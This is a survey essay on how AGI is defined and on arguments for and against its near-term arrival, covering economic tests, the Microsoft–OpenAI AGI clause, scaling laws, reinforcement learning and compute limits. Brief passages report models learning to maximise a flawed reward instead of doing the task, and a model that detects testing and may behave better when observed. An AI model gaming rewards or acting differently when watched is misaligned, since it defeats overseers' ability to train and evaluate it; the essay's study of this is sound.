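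In September 2026, on the first trading day after Huang posted that AGI had arrived, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who attributed the gains to Astra, which he said had made OpenAI the leader for the first time in about a year. If Luria is right, traders cared about the model, not whether it was called AGI. One day's share prices can't settle whether he is, since many other things affect them.

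### Can a laboratory test an economic definition?

Narayanan and Kapoor find the definition in OpenAI's charter attractive because they care about impact, and an AI that outperformed humans at most economically valuable work would obviously have a lot of it. But they object that the definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of the system, so testing for it in a laboratory is a "category error".

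A medical researcher's job can include running large trials on people, and society won't, and shouldn't, let an AI do that on its own authority. So no AI can take over that job, however capable it becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this is an extreme case, but they think almost every job has some obstacle of this kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy as a whole, but its parts are easier to test. A company can give an AI last month's invoices and compare its work with the bookkeeper's, and they themselves urge businesses to run careful experiments before automating anything. But the company can't learn from such a trial how customers, rivals and lawmakers will respond once thousands of firms automate the same work.

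Prices cause a further problem, because people move to new tasks as the old ones become cheap. Suppose an economy consists of $60 of office work and $40 of care work. An AI learns to do all the office work better than people, so it outperforms them at 60% of economically valuable work and counts as AGI. If competition then cuts the price of office work to a tenth, that work is worth only $6 out of $46, or 13%, and the same AI no longer counts as AGI.

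One solution is to freeze the list of jobs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a threshold common in forecasting, which is AI that could feasibly do more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not anyone adopts it. This keeps the target fixed but ignores any jobs that people invent later.

All of this also counts against defining AGI by its impact. As Narayanan and Kapoor accept, such a definition can't help anyone prepare, because nobody can apply it until diffusion is largely complete. But none of this counts against *measuring* impact. An economist who tracks how many hours firms spend on bookkeeping each year has the difficult task of separating AI's effect from the effects of other changes, but doesn't have to say what year AGI arrived.

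### Objections to the word itself

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly for businesses and governments. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, address researchers. The sixteen of them, who include employees of Google and the AI company Hugging Face as well as academics, describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people who use the same word assume that they share a goal.
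- **Supercharging bad science:** vague concepts make claims hard to refute. One team took a model's ability to link objects to their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination".
- **Presuming value-neutrality:** a definition can look purely technical and still contain a judgement about which abilities are worth having. Their example is the "universal intelligence" of Legg and Hutter.
- **Goal lottery:** money, prestige or luck can make a goal popular when it has little merit.
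- **Generality debt:** developers who promise a tool for everything can put off deciding what it is for.
- **Normalized exclusion:** the field leaves out other disciplines and communities that should have a say in its goals.

They would not be happy with an economic replacement for AGI either. Their main example of the goal lottery is the charter's definition, which they accuse of reducing scientific and social questions to economic ones. They are also wary of Chollet's ARC benchmarks, which they think encourage companies to chase high scores. They prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. That seems sensible for planning a research project, but it is less useful to a government that wants to know how wide a range of work AI will soon be able to do, because that is a question about generality.

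The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make a political objection in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They also had a book to promote, *The AI Con*. They say that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of whoever is trying to build it, and that claims about AGI are a "cover for abandoning the current social contract". For example, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said we shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also think that promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a huge data-centre project, and a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states.

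If they are right, voters should be suspicious of anyone who wants money or leniency now in exchange for AGI later. But that wouldn't mean the technology is weak. Hanna and Bender describe ChatGPT as proficient only at predicting words, which is harder to defend now that OpenAI's models have solved a famous problem in mathematics.

Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of Wired, also wanted to drop the label. In an April 2025 column in the Taipei Times, he suggested that people keep asking of each system, "What does it actually do?" That question is about capability, so giving up on defining AGI doesn't require turning to economic statistics. But Lichfield thought that tests of individual tasks leave out most of what people do in a working day, such as weighing conflicting priorities, abandoning failing plans and dealing with irrational colleagues.

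### Executives who play the term down

Some of the people who talk most about AGI say the term hardly matters. At a conference in 2025, Sam Altman said the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", according to AI Magazine (2025), because people define it differently, and often the same person uses different definitions. When CNBC asked him that August whether GPT-5 brought AGI any closer, he called AGI "not a super useful term", according to Newsio (2025). He mentioned one definition, AI that does a significant amount of the world's work, but objected that the nature of work keeps changing. He has also predicted that AGI will pass with "surprisingly little" effect on society, according to Windows Central.

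Altman has reasons to prefer a vague target. OpenAI has raised a lot of money on the promise of AGI, and nobody can hold it to a promise that has no agreed meaning. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, suspected another motive. The newsletter enlightenedspectator quotes him as calling Altman's remark "a way for the company to steer clear of regulation". Hanna and Bender think the term helps AI companies avoid accountability, while Tegmark thinks dropping the term helps them do so. Both could be true, at different times or with different audiences. Fortune (2025) described a wider retreat from talk of AGI that summer. Schmidt was part of that retreat, although in April he had still expected AGI within three to five years.

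In Patel's *Satya Nadella*, a podcast interview from February 2025, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for AI companies to claim an AGI milestone for themselves. He said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. At the time, Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so Nadella had an incentive to dismiss any AGI claim OpenAI might make.

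Jensen Huang has both dismissed AGI as a milestone and announced its arrival. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, he said that for many tasks "we've already achieved AGI" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless". He told investors that what mattered was that AI does useful work and generates "profitable tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text that models process and their providers charge for), and that more computing power, which Nvidia sells, would generate more of them. Eleven days later he posted that AGI had arrived, with 400,000 more Nvidia chips to follow. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and held $99 billion of shares in its own customers. These interests don't make Huang wrong, but he could expect either message to help Nvidia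 sell chips.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

For almost seven years, a lot of money depended on when AGI arrived, under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, pieces together the contract's history from public statements. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The finance columnist Matt Levine later imagined OpenAI's board declaring AGI, paying its investors the maximum return they had agreed to, and ending the relationship.

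The only public definition was in the charter, and it is far too vague for a contract on this scale. As Aguilera Briones notes, OpenAI also seems to have had the initial say over whether AGI had arrived, even though it stood to gain from saying yes.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a more concrete definition, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a bizarre definition of intelligence, because OpenAI could reach the figure with a monopoly on some narrow product, or miss it with a brilliant system because competitors kept prices low. It makes more sense as a commercial term, since it protected Microsoft's access until OpenAI could afford to pay its investors in full. Even so, the companies could have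 disagreed about whether a system had the ability to generate those profits long before anyone earned them.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until the panel did so, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

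Two months later, the companies removed most of the link. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the clause no longer applied. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, noting that the public documents don't explain why the companies made the change or whether the panel still has any role.

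While the clause was in force, a declaration of AGI would have had very large consequences for Microsoft, so Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong that it would have no implications for businesses. But those consequences came from the contract, not the technology. Microsoft and OpenAI had strong incentives and plenty of lawyers to make a definition work, yet they revised the arrangement repeatedly and ended up with fixed dates, which are much easier to verify. This suggests that a definition is hard to maintain when each side would profit from a different verdict, though it doesn't prove that no workable definition exists.

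### Economic replacements for AGI

People with no contract to protect have also proposed economic tests. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested an "employment test" in 2005. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes his view that a system with human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid". His test would measure progress by the share of jobs that machines can do acceptably.

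At the start of 2026 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, proposed a work-based version of the Turing test. A judge designs several days of work for a computer with internet access, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Because the judge chooses the work, developers can't prepare for specific questions the way they can with a fixed benchmark.

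Huang used a different standard on a podcast in March 2026. Asked when AGI would arrive, he answered "I think it's now", according to Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'*. Roytburg reports that Huang took AGI to mean the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. He didn't mention this standard when he declared AGI again in September. Luria thought Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this would remain "a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, did it. Those are very different achievements, and it is unclear which would meet Huang's standard.

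| Measure | What it counts | Could overstate AI's abilities if | Could understate them if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Share of jobs machines can do | a separate narrow machine does each job | law or custom reserves jobs for people |
| Ng's work test | Quality of several days' work at a computer | the judge picks work that happens to suit software | most people would fail too, since the standard is a skilled worker |
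| Nadella's 10% growth | Growth in world output | the economy is rebounding from a slump | firms adopt AI slowly |
| Huang's billion-dollar company | Market value of one firm | investors overpay, or a simple app becomes a hit | rivals with the same AI drive prices down |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's $100 billion | Profits that OpenAI's systems could generate | OpenAI has a monopoly on a narrow product | competition passes the gains to customers |

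A test that counts only finished tasks also leaves out the time people spend supervising the AI. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours, so he saved little time.

Nadella's benchmark, economic growth of 10% a year, is the least direct measure of the machine itself. An economy growing at that rate doubles in a little over seven years. Nadella said the Industrial Revolution brought this kind of growth, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that annual growth in that period averaged below 3%, so it would not have met his benchmark. He was also loose about the number, mentioning 7% in the same answer, and 5% after inflation for developed countries.

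Economic growth is also a slow signal. Patel asked Nadella why, if he thought AI might add $10 trillion a year to the world economy, Microsoft was investing only $80 billion instead of ten times as much. Nadella replied that supply has to match demand, and that he watches the revenue from customers' use of AI models. So even he relies on a quicker measure than economic growth for his own decisions.

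Aguilera Briones objects that economic value "is not a cognitive property". A machine can replace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's mind, and a machine could match people at things nobody pays for, such as noticing that a friend is upset. These are reasons not to define intelligence by growth or profits, but they don't count against studying growth or profits for their own sake. Aguilera Briones accepts that the effect on work may be what society cares about.

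### Replacing generality with speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues want a new target that is neither economic nor general. They deny that humans have general intelligence. Magnus Carlsen is often called the greatest chess player in history, but an ordinary computer program can easily beat him. They think we call him good at chess only because other people are worse, and we feel our intelligence is general because we can't see the countless problems we would be hopeless at.

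Their alternative is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's view, except that they object to the word "general" and to using human performance as the benchmark. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. For example, an AI built only to predict protein structures should do so better than one that also has to do laundry.

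Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have both said that the claim about humans confuses *general* intelligence with *universal* intelligence, which would mean doing well in every possible environment. A human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but most people who call humans general mean only that we can learn a very wide range of things that matter to us, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept this.

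They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. This rules out a machine that is best at everything. It has much less bearing on the problems people face, because those share a lot of structure, and one method could be very good at most of them.

Speed of adaptation is attractive because a tester needn't list every skill in advance. But the tester still has to choose some tasks, decide how well the system must do them, and decide whether to count hours, examples or computing costs. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", which they leave undefined, suggesting economic value or social agreement as options. People would therefore still have to argue about what is valuable. Yann LeCun, one of the four co-authors, also has an interest in the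 outcome, because the paper recommends "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will behave, and his start-up, AMI Labs, is building them.

### Fixing the definition before judging the claim

Aguilera Briones argues that AGI needs a definition because otherwise nobody can judge whether it has arrived. But different definitions lead to different verdicts on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Someone who counts individual tasks can accept this claim. Hendrycks and colleagues would reject it because they require systems to match such an adult in all ten of their domains. Under an economic definition, the answer depends on evidence about replacing workers, which the claim doesn't include. Aguilera Briones reached these verdicts with evidence from 2024 and 2025, and newer models might do better, but the definitions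 would still differ on what counts.

The proposed remedy is to decide, before anyone looks at the results, which tasks to use, which people to compare the AI with, whether the AI must act without prompting, and how the rules may change later. Aguilera Briones also wants a record of who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who can appeal. Huang's announcement would do badly on all of these requirements. Forrester reports that Gary Marcus called it "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

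Critics of AI companies can also change the standard for AGI. Marcus helped write the ten-domain definition, and Forrester complains that he then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, some of which seem closer to superintelligence. A definition fixed in advance would make it harder for both Huang and Marcus to change the standard.

The framework is untested. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, so nobody knows whether other people would give the same scores. Aguilera Briones also admits that wider adoption of the framework would be professionally rewarding.

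A fixed definition would answer half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. People could tell when a system had met it, but the system might still go unused for years. Whether that matters depends on the definition's purpose. Aguilera Briones wants a definition that can settle public disputes, and notes that one meant to trigger protective measures should work differently, because a false alarm is often better than a late one. Anthropic and OpenAI already have safety policies with this protective purpose, in which capability thresholds can lead them to restrict a model. A company can decide today to delay any model able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, without knowing whether that model is AGI.

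## Theoretical arguments for and against AGI within a few years

A company that sets a capability threshold today has to guess how soon its models will reach it. The main arguments for and against expecting AGI soon are based on how developers build the models. Both sides mostly use a cognitive definition of AGI, somewhere near minimal AGI.

### More computing power and better algorithms

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict the next word of a text, and its average error is the pretraining loss. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and his colleagues found that this loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, or "compute". Roughly,

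L(C) = a × C^(−0.05)

where C is the number of calculations in the training run, L is the loss and a is a constant. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and the next cut of 11% takes ten times as much again. Steady progress therefore needs exponential growth in compute.

That growth has occurred so far. According to the *Trends in AI* dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, training compute for leading language models has been growing about fivefold a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations.

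Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which agree that this amount halves every six to eight months. Algorithms therefore become three to four times as efficient each year, and the two trends together are equivalent to a 15-fold to 20-fold annual increase in compute. Some estimates are far higher, such as the one in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. A critic replied that this estimate depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily match them with much less.

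In December 2026 Anthropic published its loss figures for the first time (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026; detailed account in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Its loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model from November 2026 is at 0.225. Kaplan believes algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. He thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in a single training run.

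backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the second stage of training. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest models, such as Fable, could have used more.

"Algorithmic progress" often covers everything except compute, including better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated data from model design by training small models that combined each year's public designs with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. They warn that small models probably benefit more from clean data than large ones do, and that new designs may have mattered mainly by making very large training runs possible. If data matter as much at full scale, pretraining could stall when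 good text runs out, unless models can write useful training text themselves. Patel and Han didn't test that, and they have no particular reason to expect a stall.

The scaling argument is weakest in the step from loss to ability. The formula predicts how well a model will predict text, but nobody has a formula for the loss at which a model will be able to run a plumbing company's accounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, made a similar point about OpenAI's loss figures when he said that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

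### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

The second stage of training relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the solution, so the model can become better than any available teacher. Optimists conclude that developers can eventually train a model to do any task whose result they can check.

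Kaplan's figures show how much this stage can add. The index in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within each company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
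| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. They scored 15 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no improvement in pretraining, while GPT-4.5, with much better pretraining, scored below both. Kaplan chose these examples to argue against an OpenAI proposal for shared limits on pretraining loss, but the broader record is consistent with them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models.

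Reinforcement learning also amplifies flaws in the scoring. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and according to 机器之心, a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task as intended. "Any task whose result can be checked" therefore includes only tasks with a check the model can't cheat.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In the modern version of the argument, which concerns software, AI that is good at AI research would find better algorithms, which would make better AI, which would do more research.

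This loop doesn't have to accelerate, because the easy discoveries come first. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to compare the two forces:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If efficiency doubles every time research inputs double, r is 1.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling its efficiency doubles the research it can do. Suppose also that the first doubling takes six months. The second requires 2^(1/r) times as much research, but the AI works twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long.

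- If r = 2, successive doublings take 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. Progress accelerates.
- If r = 1, every doubling takes 6 months.
- If r = 0.5, they take 6, 12, 24 and 48 months, and the loop fizzles out.

So progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and r depends on what counts as an input. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research inputs double, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6. If inputs quadruple instead, r is about 0.8. Quadrupling is plausible. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that growth rate for Anthropic and a tripling each year for OpenAI, although much of that money pays for serving customers.

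Davidson points out that estimates of r might be too high because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his made-up example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 calculations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, an apparent gain of about three. But with only the 10^25 calculations that the company used in 2025, the new methods might do no better than the old ones would with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5. If the supply of chips stays fixed, the smaller number is the relevant one. Davidson expects the correction to be minor, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. He wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

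Experiments are a bigger problem for the argument, because researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and that takes chips and time however clever the researcher is. If thinking and experiments are equally important inputs and the amount of experimentation is fixed, doubling the thinking multiplies research by only √2, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that many experiments need, so the threshold is probably between 1 and 2.

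This kind of weak link already shows up in practice. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is just part of the researchers' work, and improving algorithms also depends on experiments.

Some people think the feedback from AI speeding up AI research is now visible in the loss figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once.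 Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Anthropic's models also began improving about twice as fast in late 2025. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when agents were too weak to do much AI research. Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. Each company has sped up once on this measure. A second speed-up at either company, without a new training method or a delayed expansion to explain it, would be much better evidence that AI progress is feeding back into AI research.

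### Learning on the job

The most common objection to AGI within a few years is that a model stops learning when its developer releases it, because its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed. Developers could keep training the model while it is in use, but training a neural network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s.

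After a few months, the plumbing company's bookkeeper knows which customers pay late but always pay, which supplier double-bills, and what the owner means by "soon". She also works faster. An AI may have been trained on far more accounting text than she has read, but each morning the only information it has about the company is what is in the records and notes.

The best reply is that notes and a large working memory might be enough. Astra's success in unfamiliar games suggests that models can learn quickly within a task when the software preserves their reasoning. Developers also replace their models often (Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August), and each new model can include general lessons from its predecessors' work. All copies of a model share these lessons, unlike bookkeepers, who each have to learn them separately.

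This reply is convincing for knowledge that someone can write down, but less so for skill, because reading detailed notes on the violin doesn't make anyone a violinist. Researchers could settle how much this matters in office work by giving an agent the same job for six months without changing its weights, and comparing its error rate each month with a new hire's. If the person keeps improving and the agent levels off after a week, the objection is right.

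Learning inefficiently from text is a separate weakness. When text is plentiful, this only makes training more expensive, but it becomes an obstacle in a field with few examples, such as repairing a machine that went on sale last month.

### World models

Yann LeCun, whose start-up is building an alternative, has argued for years that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI. One of his arguments is mathematical. A model writes its answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of being a mistake that ruins the answer, and mistakes are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is

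P = (1 − e)^n

If a model makes an average of one fatal mistake per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never is. Long chains of reasoning should therefore nearly always fail.

LeCun's argument no longer holds, because its formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice an error, go back and try something else. One uncorrected error anywhere would have invalidated OpenAI's computer-checked proof on Navier–Stokes, but agents that use a proof checker can find and repair their errors.

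He also argues that text leaves out most of what we know about the world. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in around 10^14 bytes by sight, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Much of what the child learns this way, such as what happens when you tilt a full cup, is so obvious that people rarely write it down. His world models would learn it from video and use their predictions to plan.

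Experiments on small networks give some support to both sides. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the board state from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match the altered board. So predicting a sequence can produce a model of whatever generated it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a network on taxi routes in New York. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads, and it did much worse when forced to take detours. Prediction seems to produce an internal model that is good enough for the training data but may be wrong elsewhere.

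Defenders of current methods can reply that leading models now train on images and video as well as text, and that a cognitive definition of AGI may not require much physical intuition. A fair test would put two robots in unfamiliar kitchens, one controlled by a system based on a language model and the other by the kind of system LeCun favors. The objection fails if the first robot clears the table just as well as the second.

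### Tasks without an answer key, and physical work

Reinforcement learning needs a score, which can be slow, expensive or impossible to get. A computer can test a short program in a second, but it may take a year to learn whether a hiring decision was good, and even then the outcome could be due to luck. Appellate judging is even harder to score, because nobody can compare a model's reasons with reasons the judges never wrote down.

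Developers can partly get around this by having other models grade answers against a written list of criteria, since recognising good work is often easier than producing it. They also hope that skills will transfer, so that a model that learns to check its assumptions in mathematics may start checking them in a business plan.

Kaplan has some preliminary evidence that training transfers better in stronger models. Anthropic put four models through the same second stage of training, then used automated audits to look for bad behaviour, which can't be graded against a simple answer key. The score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 in the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 in the most capable, Fable 5.2. But Fable was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, so its score may be lower partly because it behaves better in tests.

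Decisions with delayed but objective outcomes would make a better test. Someone could ask successive models to rank a hundred research proposals, seal the rankings, and wait two years to see which projects succeeded. If models that improve at mathematics also improve at ranking proposals, the lack of immediately checkable answers is a smaller obstacle than sceptics think.

Physical tasks are harder to learn by trial and error than digital ones. A robot can't fold a million shirts overnight the way a program can attempt a million proofs, and it may tear some of the shirts. Simulation helps when the simulated cloth behaves like real cloth. This objection is strong against the claim that AI will soon do *all* economically valuable work, but very weak against the claim that minimal AGI will arrive soon.

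### Chips, power and money

Training compute can't grow much faster than the supply of chips forever. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and developers closed much of the gap by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown 1.4-fold a year, which combined with the growth in chip capacity would increase training compute about 4.6-fold a year.

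Training runs can't keep getting longer, because there are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and leading developers will probably reach this limit around 2027. If nothing else changes, growth in training compute would then drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Growth in the supply of new chips has slowed too. After a surge in 2023, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

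Training and serving customers also compete for the same chips. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Newer hardware relieves some of the pressure. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Electricity limits how many chips a company can run in one place. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 calculations would be feasible by the end of the decade, limited mainly by power and chip production. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, an increase that would take a little under four years if compute grew fivefold each year.

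Money may be the first limit on growth in computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If spending kept quadrupling every year, it would reach $640 billion in two years and over $2.5 trillion in three. No company has ever had annual revenue close to $2.5 trillion, so growth in spending has to slow well before then.

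Kaplan's disclosure is the strongest argument against all of these limits. If frontier models need fewer than 10^26 calculations, the ceiling on a single training run is far off and hardly matters. But he also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A shortage of chips would then also slow the discovery of better algorithms. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. If compute growth slows around 2027 and the index keeps rising at the same rate, algorithms can make up for scarce chips.

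### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) make the much stronger claim that they have proved nobody can build human-like AI by training it on data in any practical amount of time.

They imagine an engineer with ideal conditions: error-free data about human behaviour, as much as she has time to use, and any learning method she likes. In each situation s, some set of behaviours B_s, out of all possible behaviours B, counts as human-like. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that beats random guessing:

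Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking an acceptable behaviour at random, n is the length of the situation's description, and ε(n) is a margin that may be small but mustn't shrink too quickly as n grows.

The proof works by reduction. Computer scientists already know that it is hard to tell data generated by a short program from data that no short program can predict. Suppose the engineer had an efficient method for her problem, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. She could then run it on the data and tell which kind they were by checking whether the resulting program beat chance. So no such method exists unless a widely believed conjecture about hard problems is false.

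*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The proof requires the learning method to work on data from practically any source, including sources that behave nothing like people. Human behaviour is one highly structured source, and it may be far easier to learn than the worst case. Similarly, schools produce timetables every year even though no known method efficiently solves every possible timetabling problem.

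To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. Guerzhoy adds that they would have to account for the built-in biases of real learning systems, which make some patterns much easier to learn than others. Both tasks look very difficult.

His objection seems decisive against the claim about AGI. The claim is also doubtful because the theorem requires only slightly better performance than chance, and language models choose sensible replies in conversation far more often than that. A defender could answer that the theorem describes how difficulty grows as situations get longer, so success at any fixed length can't refute it. But for the same reason, the theorem can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. Only a proof about data with a realistic human structure, not a benchmark result, would settle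 this dispute.

### Sceptical predictions after 2026

In 2024 and 2025, many sceptics said that pretraining had stopped producing much improvement, which was true at OpenAI. Mowshowitz observes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, the company's loss figures hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of its progress in that time came from the second stage of training. The loss began falling quickly with GPT-5.3, so the sceptics were wrong to think that the stall would last.

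Predictions that language models would keep failing at rigorous proof and unfamiliar puzzles have been less accurate. In spring 2025, no model in a widely cited test scored above 5% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Models achieved gold-medal results at olympiads within months, and the solution to Navier–Stokes followed in September 2026. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 overturned the prediction about puzzles.

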